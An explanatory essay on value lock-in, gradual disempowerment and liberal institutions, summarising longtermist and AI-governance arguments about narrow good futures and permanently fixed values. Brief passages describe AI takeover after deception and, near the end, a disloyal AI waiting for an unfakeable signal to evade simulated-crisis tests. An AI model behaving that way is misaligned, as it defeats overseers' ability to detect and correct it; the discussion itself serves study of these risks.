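# Value lock-in, gradual disempowerment and whether liberal institutions can prevent them

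## What value lock-in and gradual disempowerment mean

Value lock-in and gradual disempowerment are two ways humanity could survive and still lose most of what its future could have offered. Value lock-in happens when everyone who holds power comes to act on a narrow range of values, and other values no longer have a real chance of replacing it. Gradual disempowerment happens when artificial intelligence (AI) takes over the work and decisions that societies used to need people for, so people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. Philosophers, legal scholars and AI researchers disagree about how likely these outcomes are and whether ordinary markets and democratic government can prevent them.

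### Longtermism and catastrophes that people survive

Much of the concern about both outcomes comes from longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. The philosopher William MacAskill proposed the word in 2017 and explained it in *'Longtermism'* (2019). His version starts from the premise that a person's wellbeing matters equally whenever that person lives. Economists, by contrast, typically discount future wellbeing by something like 1.5 per cent a year, so a benefit five hundred years away counts for about 0.06 per cent of the same benefit today.

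MacAskill wanted a new word partly because "existential risk" made people think only of extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined the term more widely in 2002, to cover outcomes that would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, divides such outcomes into extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which nobody recovers, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation carries on in a terrible form. According to an EA Forum entry, he further divides dystopias by who wants them: nobody, some of the people living in them, or most. Gradual disempowerment best fits the kind nobody wants, since everyone could dislike where it leads.

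An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys most of the value the future could have had, whether or not anyone dies. Hilary Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) shows why a definition based on extinction alone fails. Every species dies out eventually, so only early extinction could count. Humans might also evolve into, or build, successors whose lives go just as well, so even early extinction might not be a catastrophe. And some of the worst possibilities leave people alive, such as a permanent world totalitarian regime that keeps most future people in misery.

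Greaves also points out that if a catastrophe is an event that in fact destroys most of the future's value, nobody living just after a worldwide totalitarian takeover could be sure that one had occurred, because the regime might fall in thirty years. Greaves prefers a definition in terms of expected value, which is the average value of possible futures, weighted by their probability. On that definition, people could call the takeover a catastrophe at once, but they would be making a forecast.

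MacAskill popularized the idea of lock-in in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He compares present society to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may set into something beautiful or deformed, or shatter. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes the passage and identifies three contentious claims behind it: that society is still fairly easy to shape, that people today can influence future values, and that history tends to move from flexibility to rigidity. MacAskill would rather avoid value lock-in altogether. If it is coming anyway, he wants open-minded and "morally exploratory" values to last (quoted in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, 2023).

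### Lock-in and persistent path-dependence

Most of the later debate draws on the definition of lock-in given by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2023) in *AGI and Lock-in*. They examine whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would allow someone to fix values permanently. They define lock-in as an event after which some feature of the world has far fewer likely long-run outcomes than before. Likelihood is judged by an imagined, extremely well-informed observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still cannot predict the weather. Human extinction would be a lock-in, and so would the departure of many independent groups of settlers into space if nobody could ever coordinate them again.

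Value lock-in applies the idea to the values of powerful actors. Suppose that today any of a hundred moral, religious or political outlooks might come to direct the governments, companies or AI systems with real power. A century later, every powerful actor holds one of three, and all are very unlikely ever to adopt any of the other ninety-seven. Value lock-in has then happened, even if the three camps still quarrel and governments still rise and fall. A lock-in need not last for ever. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also count one that ends after a billion years, when humanity's descendants meet an alien civilisation, provided the lock-in makes a large difference to how good the future is.

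Lock-in in this sense can be good or bad. A society might want to secure basic human rights permanently, and some stability may be necessary to stop anyone from locking in bad values later. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest institutions that resist every source of change except a few approved ones, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. They acknowledge as a weakness that their definition does not distinguish a ruler who rashly imposes a first guess from a society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind. MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) that lock-in can matter without being an existential catastrophe, because the values and institutions that become fixed this century could make the future somewhat better or worse.

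Values could also stop changing without anyone deciding that they should. The economist Robin Hanson, reviewing MacAskill's book in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), complains that the book mixes up two processes. In one, an undying power with stable values takes over the world and forbids any departure from them. In the other, there is no ruler for a rebellion to remove, and many groups keep competing until the values that best help their holders win become the most common.

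MacAskill has come to find "lock-in" an awkward term because it suggests people who cannot get out. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, he points to rulers who could change course but never will. For example, the members of a ruling group might live indefinitely and be able to rewrite any law, yet never want a different society. MacAskill regards such cases as central. Ord's earlier definition, on which lock-in makes key aspects of the future "almost impossible to change", fits them badly because these rulers could make the changes. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid that definition because it is hard to say whether powerful actors are able to make changes that engineers have designed them to dislike.

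MacAskill therefore prefers the term persistent path-dependence, which means an effect that could easily not have occurred and that lasts for a large part of civilisation's lifetime. He adds that such an effect matters to choices today only if it also predictably changes how good the future is likely to be. His example is whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world after the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The winner's system of government might later change dramatically, but its victory could still have made the future better or worse. The Forethought essay concedes that lock-in, as defined in 2023, is a large amount of predictable path-dependence, with no sharp line between the two.

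### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them, without a sudden takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) begins with how people get what they want now. Customers can buy coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas want wages, and customers have money to spend mainly because they do paid work too.

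Kulveit and colleagues call a social system aligned to the extent that it satisfies what people want. They distinguish explicit alignment, which comes from deliberate acts such as voting and buying, from implicit alignment, which comes from the system's need for human work and cooperation. For example, a government that depends on its people for taxes and soldiers has a reason to keep them alive and fairly content even if it never holds an election. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will weaken both kinds of alignment together.

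They also distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps richer than today, while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. This form is easy to miss because growth figures would look excellent. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford land, energy or food while the economy booms, because AI systems outbid them.

People already delegate many decisions to pilots, doctors and software, so delegation cannot be a catastrophe in itself. Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that disempowerment is permanent only when people have lost both meaningful influence and any realistic way to regain it. Meaningful influence is the practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape the main objectives, challenge decisions and revise the rules under which AI systems operate.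 It does not require a human to supervise every machine.

Two quantities keep these conditions apart. The first, *H*, runs from 0 to 1 and stands for how much influence people have at a given moment. The second is a probability:

*Q* = P(no permanent loss of influence | a hazardous process is under way)

Sienicki and Sienicki offer no way to measure *H* and estimate no value for *Q*. The notation is useful mainly for distinguishing how much influence people have today (*H*) from their prospects of winning it back (*Q*), since *H* can be low while *Q* is high. Even a low *Q* is a forecast and does not prove that the point of no return has passed. Anyone who claims that the loss is permanent has to explain why people would remain unable to reverse it, and a long period without recovery is not enough to show this.

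### Four cases

Value lock-in can occur while people remain in charge. For example, if parents could choose their children's moral outlook, nearly all of them might choose the prevailing one. People would still hold every office and vote in every election, but new generations would no longer bring new moral views. MacAskill raises this worry in the Forethought essay.

In a second world, AI systems run the companies, ministries and newspapers, and compete with one another. Competition keeps altering their aims, so the goals dominant in one century have vanished by the next. People live comfortably but have no say in decisions. This is disempowerment without value lock-in, because the values of those in power keep changing over a wide range. If people can never regain their influence, however, their disempowerment is itself locked in.

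Gradual disempowerment and value lock-in both happen if those AI systems' goals later become fixed, perhaps because the systems regularly check one another against stored copies of their original versions. People have then lost their influence, and the values that direct the future no longer change.

A terrible government may involve neither value lock-in nor gradual disempowerment. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", an example that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use, ended after twelve years when Germany lost the Second World War. The Nazis wanted their values to last and left their subjects almost no influence over the government, but foreign armies could still destroy it. The difficulty about timing that Greaves raises applies here too, since nobody in 1940 could be certain that Germany would lose.

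### How both differ from a sudden AI takeover

In Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment, AI improves in small steps, and companies and governments hand over authority because rivals who do so outperform them. This can happen without the abrupt takeover that discussions of AI risk have more often concerned, in which AI systems with aims of their own seize control, possibly after a period of deception. Making every AI system follow its designer's intentions would address the main cause of a takeover, but Kulveit and colleagues hold that it would not be enough to stop gradual disempowerment.

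Value lock-in can happen while humans remain in control, since perfectly obedient AI systems could help a human ruler fix values in place. An AI takeover might also end in value lock-in, if the victorious systems kept their goals. MacAskill notes in the Forethought essay that such systems would probably build a civilisation of their own. Anyone who calls a takeover bad for the long term is therefore comparing the quality of two futures, and judging that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one.

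### Liberal institutions, and two questions about the future

Liberal institutions are democratically governed market economies with elections, individual rights and separated powers, such as courts that can overrule a president. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) use the term in this broad sense in *Liberalism Forever*, unrelated to the American contrast between liberals and conservatives. The rights they mean include property, contract, speech and voting. Countries combine these elements in different proportions.

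Goldstein and Salib separate two easily confused questions. The first is which outcomes would be best, including what values should prevail and who should have what. The second is which institutions tend to reach good outcomes. Someone can be confident about the second and unsure about the first, much as they can trust trial by jury without knowing whether a particular defendant is guilty.

They illustrate the gap with invented numbers. A small group with good morals could try to seize power, end democracy and steer society towards a future worth 50 per cent of the physically possible maximum, with a 20 per cent chance of success. Keeping markets and democracy would yield 45 per cent for certain. If failure yields nothing, the seizure of power is worth 0.2 × 50 = 10 per cent on average, less than a quarter of the value of the liberal course. Someone who compares only the two end states will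 miss this and prefer the seizure of power.

The result depends on the numbers, and with a 95 per cent chance of success the seizure would have a slightly better average outcome. The two questions are still connected, because calculating an average requires a measure of what is good. Goldstein and Salib mostly measure welfare by how far people get what they prefer, and a reader who thinks people can prefer the wrong things may rank the same institutions differently.

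MacAskill; Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman; and Kulveit and colleagues think that AI could remove conditions, such as the mortality of rulers and the need for human work, that have so far kept values changing and societies responsive to people. Goldstein and Salib answer that such forecasts leave out how voters, legislatures and markets respond to trouble. They expect liberal societies to adapt as they did during industrialisation, though they accept that the institutions will need updating, "perhaps radically". The dispute is largely about whether people will still have the power to update their institutions when they see the need.

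## The argument that good futures are a narrow target

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that if humanity survives but nobody makes a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcome, it is likely to miss most of the value it could have achieved, even in many futures that look wonderful. They compare a near-best future to a small, distant island that a ship is unlikely to reach by drifting. If they are right, value lock-in is more worrying than it would be if almost any peaceful and prosperous future came close to the best one available, since it would then hardly matter which values became fixed.

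Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale puts extinction at 0 and the "best feasible future", one better than 99.99 per cent of the possibilities, at 1. A eutopia scores at least 0.9 and a "mostly-great" future at least 0.5. The scores in between come from choices between gambles. If someone prefers a coin toss between the best feasible future and near-term extinction to a guaranteed pleasant future, they value the pleasant future at less than 0.5. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion is not intuitive on this scale, since few people would stake an already wonderful world on a coin toss.

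### Flaws that people may not notice

Since farming began, most people have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women, brutal punishment and rigid hierarchy. Often the wrong was not obvious at the time, even to its victims. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the present is no different, and point to the tens of billions of farm animals that live in misery every year. People who care little about animals have other reasons to agree. Opponents of abortion can point to the more than 70 million abortions a year, and cosmopolitans to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases.

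These outlooks conflict, so the list is weak evidence for any one of the alleged wrongs, but it does show how rarely a society satisfies any given moral outlook. An optimist can still reply that wealth and technology will remove the flaws. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, free to live as they like, with war gone, nature restored and very little animal suffering. "Easygoing liberalism" is their name for the view that such a world is at least mostly great. Goldstein and Salib reject that label for their own position, because they strongly favour futures with far more, and far richer, beings.

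A common-sense utopia could still go wrong in ways that its inhabitants would not mind. Its population might stay small when a larger one would have been much better, or grow large when the right aim was fewer, better lives. People might own digital minds as they own software today, or give them the vote and soon be outvoted by a fast-growing digital population. If only good experiences matter, a civilisation devoted to art and achievement wastes most of its resources, but if knowledge and friendship matter too, a galaxy of blissful machines wastes nearly all of them. Whoever reaches other star systems first might keep them, or every living person might get an equal share and many might squander it. On most of these questions, every option looks terrible from some reasonable moral standpoint.

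### Value as a product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a single flaw can do so much damage because the value of the future behaves like a product. Suppose that ten separate matters count, and society gets each of them 80 per cent right:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

If the value of a future is the product of its scores on ten dimensions, a future that scores 80 per cent on every dimension achieves about 11 per cent of the best possible value. A future with equal scores would need about 93 per cent on each dimension to achieve half of the best possible value. A single low score also greatly reduces the total, since a future with nine perfect scores and one score of 10 per cent achieves 10 per cent of the best possible value.

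In their own model, each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five independent factors, the average product is 1/2⁵, or about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others scores 0.034, and one better than 99.9 per cent of them scores 0.48.

Multiplication suits cases in which people need one good to enjoy the rest. For example, a person with money, friends and good physical health but severe depression may have a life much closer to the median than to the best. Adding would be more natural when losing one good leaves the others intact, as when a civilisation bans one valuable kind of art.

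The model also assumes that the factors are independent, which may well not be true. A society that thinks carefully about digital minds will probably think carefully about population and suffering too. In the extreme case, where all five factors always take the same value, the average product rises from 0.03 to 0.17, and the share of futures scoring above 0.5 rises from fewer than one in a thousand to about one in eight. Anything that improves all the factors together then does a great deal of good. For example, raising each of ten factors from 0.8 to 0.9 increases their product from 11 per cent to 35 per cent.

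The model multiplies numbers between 0 and 1, and their product is never negative, so it cannot represent futures worse than extinction, such as one that spreads animal suffering to other planets. Allowing negative factors would not fix this, because two negative factors multiply to a positive number. When a reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* raised the assumption that the future will be good on balance, Moorhouse replied that he and MacAskill had set negative futures aside to keep the argument focused, and that they did not think such futures very unlikely.

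### Surviving and flourishing

In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill distinguishes surviving from flourishing. Surviving is the chance that humanity avoids extinction and any other catastrophe that leaves the future with roughly no value. Flourishing is the average value of the future if humanity avoids them, as a percentage of the value of the best future. His illustrative figures, which are close to his own views, are 80 per cent for surviving and 10 per cent for flourishing, so the future is worth on average 0.8 × 10 = 8 per cent of the best.

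If humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and a future in which it survives would be 10 per cent as good as the best possible one, the expected value of the future is 8 per cent of the best possible. Removing all risk of extinction would raise this to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 points. Making the future perfect if humanity survives would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising the value of the future if humanity survives from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing all risk of extinction.

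The ratio is *S*(1 − *F*) / *F*(1 − *S*), where *S* stands for surviving and *F* for flourishing, and it is very sensitive to both inputs. In the examples MacAskill and Philip Trammell give in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), the ratio is 361 when *S* is 95 per cent and *F* is 5 per cent, but only 1.9 when *S* is 65 per cent and *F* is 50 per cent. A large ratio comes from assuming that flourishing is low, so it cannot support the claim that good futures are a narrow target.

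MacAskill and Trammell also consider what happens if flourishing and survival are correlated. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with flourishing at 19 per cent and a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with flourishing at 1 per cent and a 38 per cent risk. Average flourishing is still 10 per cent and average risk 20 per cent. But a world just saved from catastrophe is 95 per cent likely to be badly run, so its future is worth only 1.9 per cent on average. Preventing catastrophes then does about a fifth of the good that the simple calculation suggests. Their model assumes that flourishing is positive. If the average future were worse than nothing, helping humanity to survive would do harm.

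The size of a problem is also a poor guide to what people should work on if nobody knows how to solve it. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his position, and claims only that flourishing and survival are roughly similar priorities.

### Fussy and easygoing views of value

Whether good futures are a narrow target depends on what makes a future good. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view of value "fussy" if few of the futures likely to arise without special effort score near the top, and "easygoing" if many do. They conclude that most plausible views are fussy, though the reasons differ from view to view.

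On the simplest view, value has no upper bound and grows in proportion to resources. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, is the usual example. Humanity could in principle reach about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the value of the best future. Even a society that filled every galaxy could fall far short if the best use of a given amount of matter is far better than nearly all other uses. Moorhouse and MacAskill infer that it is from the lopsided distribution of wealth, scientific citations and the benefits of health programmes. They also cite a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is thin evidence about minds that do not yet exist, but Moorhouse and MacAskill need only a fair chance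 that the pattern continues.

On unbounded views, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia confined to the solar system. Many people find this disturbing and so prefer bounded views, on which further good things eventually add almost no value.

How fussy a bounded view is depends partly on what the bound applies to. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, which probably contains a vast number of other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. The curve is practically straight over such a small change, so the view becomes as fussy as an unbounded one.

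If the bound applies only to the difference that humanity makes, the result depends on how the view combines good and bad. Suppose that a common-sense utopia around one star gets halfway to the upper limit of 1, and that an equal amount of misery gets halfway to a lower limit of −1. Suppose also that a civilisation spreads over all 10²² reachable stars, with that much misery around just one of them. If the view scores good and bad separately and then adds the scores, the good things score almost 1 and the bad things −0.5, so the total is just under 0.5 and the future falls just short of mostly great. Such a view is fussy because even a tiny proportion of suffering is enough to stop a future from being mostly great.

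An alternative is to subtract the bad from the good before applying the bound. One miserable star among 10²² then makes no noticeable difference, so the view is easygoing. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it implausible because, if vast quantities of misery and happiness exactly cancelled out, adding a single happy solar system would lift the whole from no better than extinction to mostly great. And if there is no lower limit on how bad things can get, the view can favour extinction, because a small chance of a terrible future may outweigh a large chance of an excellent one.

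Their survey of views is not exhaustive. In *The Saturation View* (Forethought, 2026), MacAskill proposes a bounded theory in which each near-copy of an existing experience adds less value than the one before. In his preferred version, each experience covers only a tiny part of the range of possible experiences, so misery around one star could hardly bring total value halfway to the lower limit. This weakens the argument from a single bad star. The theory is still demanding in another way, because endless copies of one blissful life would score poorly. A reader of the newsletter version objected that in an infinite universe every kind of experience would already exist many times over, so nothing anyone did would matter.

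### What moral uncertainty changes

Few people are certain which of these views is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider someone who divides their confidence equally between three views. On the first, which is unbounded, a common-sense utopia has a value of 0.0001. On the other two, which have an upper bound, its value is 0.8. The average is 0.53, barely enough for the common-sense utopia to count as mostly great.

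That average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future is equally large on all three views, but this assumption is optional. They compare two plans. A cautious plan offers a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia, with the rest split between eutopia and extinction. A bold plan offers a 70 per cent chance of eutopia, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia.

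The simple average strongly favours caution, mainly because one of the three views has no lower limit and puts the worst feasible future at −10,000. If each view's scores are rescaled to have the same spread, caution comes out only slightly ahead. A third method, which compares the views in pairs and looks for outcomes whose value they agree on, favours the bold plan. Moorhouse and MacAskill tentatively conclude that, on the more plausible methods, unbounded views should carry extra weight in choices between good outcomes, so the target remains narrow despite uncertainty about which view is right. Because the ranking of the plans changes with the method, it gives little reason to take large risks.

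### Reaching the target by agreement

People may still be likely to hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but engineers build aeroplanes because they aim at flight. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether future people might aim at the best outcome in the same way. The most direct route would be for most people with power to agree on what is good, be right about it, and care enough to act on it.

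They doubt this will happen. People with very different values agree today that health, wealth and freedom are good, largely because these help with almost any goal. Once technology lets people pursue their final goals precisely, a life designed for pleasure and a life designed to satisfy preferences may have little in common.

Theories about the nature of morality offer little reassurance. If there are objective moral facts, most people may find them alien, and may ignore them or avoid learning them. If there are none, people who start from different intuitions have little reason to arrive at the same detailed answers. Even two committed utilitarians could disagree about which kinds of mind and experience produce the most happiness.

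Greater wealth might make people more generous, since their own wants are easier to satisfy than a wish to improve the world. Moorhouse and MacAskill find only weak support for this so far. Billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income.

### Trade, and the threat of harm

Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in bargaining between groups with different values. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, and a minority of total utilitarians want as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups could also share resources. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care only about wisdom might together create beings with plenty of both.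 Partly because of these considerations, MacAskill has raised his estimate of the expected value of the future, given survival, from below 1 per cent of what it might be to between 5 and 10 per cent.

People who can make bargains can also make threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob hands over resources. Bob loses whether he gives in or she carries out the threat. The damage depends on how heavily bad things count. The table shows this for a world in which people carry out a small but meaningful number of threats.

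| View of value | Chance of a mostly-great future if people carry out some threats | If threats can be prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, bad subtracted from good first, bad not weighted heavily | Likely | Good |
| Bounded, bad subtracted from good first, bad weighted heavily | Unlikely | Good |
| Bounded, good and bad counted separately | Unlikely | Good |
| Unbounded | Uncertain at best | Still poor |

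Trade can also fail without threats. If only a few people hold power, there may be nobody to bargain for the right values. Under majority rule, voters might ban something they do not care about but a minority values above everything else. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied threats in depth, and there is little public research on the subject, partly because writing about threats may encourage them.

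### Whether groups that always want more can trade

Unbounded values do badly in the table even without threats. Suppose two groups each want as many galaxies as possible, value the last galaxy as much as the first, and do not mind waiting. One group can gain a galaxy only if the other loses one, so they have nothing to trade and the initial division of space does not change. Moorhouse and MacAskill note an exception if a single use of resources would serve both groups, but they think this unlikely when each group has very particular aims.

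Goldstein and Salib reply that this treats the total as fixed. One civilisation could specialise in spacecraft engines and another in turning matter into computers. Both would gain from trading, because every year of delay puts more of the universe permanently beyond reach. Even after every galaxy has an owner, inventions can get more out of each one. The principle of comparative advantage implies that even a civilisation that is far better at everything gains by concentrating on what it does best and buying the rest.

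This is a good reason to expect trade to continue, but a weaker reason to think a near-best future is within reach. Suppose the group with the right values owns 1 per cent of all resources, and new technology doubles what everyone can do with their share. The group achieves twice as much as before, but the value of the best possible future has doubled too, so the group still achieves only 1 per cent of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill need a trade that changes what the other 99 per cent of resources are used for.

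MacAskill has since described one, with Davidson and Taylor, in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026). They imagine a million people who each own a galaxy. Each person values copies of themselves a thousand times as much as something everybody likes a little, such as new civilisations full of flourishing people. Acting alone, they all make copies. If they all switch to the shared good, each gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, so each is a thousand times better off. By comparison, two groups that combine their separate aims in one project can at most double what each gets.

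Each person in this example would still prefer to keep making copies while the others switched. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor think this would be hard to prevent with voluntary contracts. They tentatively recommend spreading power widely under a government that can tax people to pay for shared goods they have voted for. Goldstein and Salib defend a similar arrangement. The scheme works only if people have some values in common, and it produces a good future only if what they all like is worth having.

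### Whether a tenth of the best is a catastrophe

A future with 10 per cent of the value of the best possible one could still be far better than the present. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse warns against picturing low-scoring futures as barren, because a world with even a hundred-thousandth of the best possible value might contain far more joy, freedom and discovery than all of history so far.

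The usual definition of existential catastrophe compares a future with what was possible, not with the present. MacAskill and Trammell treat any future within 0.1 percentage points of zero as a failure to survive. On the unbounded view that scores a common-sense utopia at 0.0001, even a permanent one would fall into the same category as extinction. Someone who measured progress from today would call that world the greatest success in history, even if they agreed on every fact about it with someone who held the unbounded view.

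People may not realise that scoring a future at 10 per cent commits them to preferring a gamble with an 11 per cent chance of the best future and an 89 per cent chance of extinction. Those who would refuse the gamble should give that future a higher score. If they score the average surviving future at 80 per cent and keep the chance of survival at 80 per cent, ending the risk of extinction and perfecting the future are each worth 16 points, so the ratio between the two falls from 36 to 1.

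Another participant in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* accepts that the target is narrow but questions whether people should aim for it. Since Moorhouse and MacAskill expect humanity to miss it, this reader would rather improve society itself, so that it moves reliably towards better futures wherever it ends up. MacAskill partly agrees. He thinks people today have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, and that committing to a particular vision now would be a great mistake.

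## The argument that values could be fixed permanently

Many emperors and dictators have wanted their rule and beliefs to last for ever, and all of them failed. *AGI and Lock-in* contains the most detailed argument that someone could now succeed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that past states did not last because rulers and citizens grew old and died, people at home rebelled, foreigners intervened, and new technology favoured new values. They argue that AGI could weaken or remove all of these causes, so past failures are not strong evidence that permanent rule will remain impossible.

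### Why past regimes did not last

Dictatorships usually survive the death of a ruler in office. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. According to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*, the regime was still in place a year later in 87 per cent of cases, against 43 per cent when the ruler left in some other way, such as a coup or civil war. The comparison probably understates how much a ruler's death destabilises a regime, because a ruler who holds office until death usually heads a secure one.

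A regime can also survive a succession and still change its values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which indicates that the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer without ageing, so it seems that a longer life alone would not have kept most dictators in power permanently.

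Rebellion has often been the greater danger. Of 69 Roman emperors, 43 were murdered, killed themselves or died in battle with a foreign enemy, according to figures in *Power laws in the Roman Empire*. Hanson (2021), in *Will tech help totalitarians?*, explains that governments fall when people with enough of the potential military power coordinate against them. Totalitarian governments therefore use spies, schools and the press to stop people from finding out who else would join a revolt, and they watch their own officials most closely. If AI systems that reliably shared a regime's goals did the work of soldiers and police, the regime would have no human supporters who could desert it and would need to fear only rebels strong enough to defeat it by force.

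Conquest matters most for small and medium-sized states. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a computer model of farming societies in the Old World, in which internal crises bring down 30 per cent of states and growing neighbours annex the rest. The largest empires in the model all collapse from within, since few rivals are strong enough to invade them. A world government might avoid conquest and still collapse from within. However, the crises in the model arise when a growing population runs out of elite positions, and a state run by machines might not have that problem.

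Foreigners can disrupt a country without invading it. Japan almost completely suppressed guns during its long isolation, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. New technology has changed values too. Farming brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and printing helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect this source of change to end when nothing important remains to invent. It might end sooner, because a group that already dominated the world with loyal AI systems could probably withstand any invention that suited its opponents.

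Holden Karnofsky (2021), a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, goes through a similar list in *Weak point in "most important century"* and singles out competition between societies as the cause of change that technology seems least likely to remove. A government with complete control at home could still face attack from abroad. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore starts from a dominant institution, with uncontested military and economic superiority over every rival, and examines whether it could last.

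### Storing values without loss

Such an institution would first need a record of its values detailed enough to settle questions that nobody had foreseen. Written texts do this poorly. Readers of the Bible, for example, cannot ask its writers about technology invented since. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution with AGI could store a whole mind and consult it. This might be a human mind, if scientists learn to run a detailed copy of a brain as software (whole-brain emulation), or an AI system that had spent a long time discussing hard cases with the institution's founders.

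The record must then stay intact. The simplest method is to keep several copies and, wherever they differ, restore the version that most of them contain. Each extra copy makes random damage much less likely to alter a majority. The same method protects calculations if several machines carry out each step and the most common answer is used in the next one. The duplication needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation of a trillion steps needs about twice as much duplication as one of a million steps.

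Keeping multiple copies works only if faults are independent. A meteorite that hits a computer destroys every copy inside it, so the institution would keep copies on several continents and replace any that it lost. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all. Formation Research, an organisation that studies lock-in, accepts this part of the argument but says that nobody has worked on it explicitly since *AGI and Lock-in* introduced it.

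### Delegating every task

Rulers have always had to rely on people with interests of their own. A dominant institution could instead use AI systems that share its goals for every task necessary for its survival, from running power stations to commanding the army. These systems would still make mistakes, but none would try to bring the institution down.

Nobody yet knows how to build such systems reliably. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that lock-in requires only an easier version of the problem. Human-level AI would be enough, so the institution would not have to control anything much more intelligent than its founders. It could also ban rival systems, which would give it time to check its own by very slow and expensive methods. The AI's values would not have to match the founders' exactly. Founders might prefer to give power permanently to a system that shared most of their values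 than to pass it down an endless line of human successors, each a little different from the last.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that if even this easier problem proves too hard, a world ruled by AI systems with unintended goals is more likely than one where ordinary human politics continues.

In his Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes how a government might use AGI to make a constitution permanent. It would train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, then design every military and police system to obey that AGI. It would periodically reload the original version to check whether later versions had remained faithful. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court. Two rival countries could similarly bind themselves to a treaty,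 provided each could verify how the other's AI systems would behave.

### Stopping drift

Even a perfectly stored mind can change as it learns. An AI system that runs a society has to take in new facts, and some may alter what it values or how it interprets its instructions. For example, an institution set up to preserve democracy might have to decide centuries later whether digital minds should vote.

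For a decision like this, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose starting a fresh copy of the original mind, which has had no chance to drift, and telling it only what it needs to know. The way it learns those facts might sway its answer, so the institution could start several copies, give them the evidence and arguments in different orders, let them compare conclusions and take a majority vote.

Suppose that each of three copies has a 10 per cent chance of error and that their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two copies err or all three do:

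3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three copies of a mind each have an independent 10 per cent chance of error, a majority vote reduces the risk to 2.8 per cent. Five copies would reduce it to about 0.9 per cent, and eleven to about 0.03 per cent. But a vote cannot correct an error that all the copies share. If there is a 5 per cent chance that some argument misleads every copy in the same way, the majority will be wrong at least 5 per cent of the time, however many copies vote. Copies of a single mind are especially likely to share mistakes, which is one reason to give them different evidence.

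Routine work needs other safeguards. The institution could often reset its systems to a version it had already tested. Systems that have to learn for years, such as those that do research, could be required to get every new design approved by supervisors who spend less time on the subject. Simulated crises would help catch disloyal systems, although a disloyal system might wait for a signal that the testers cannot fake, such as the factors of an enormous number. The institution would then have to supervise the system whenever such a signal appeared, or inspect its internal workings for hidden intentions.

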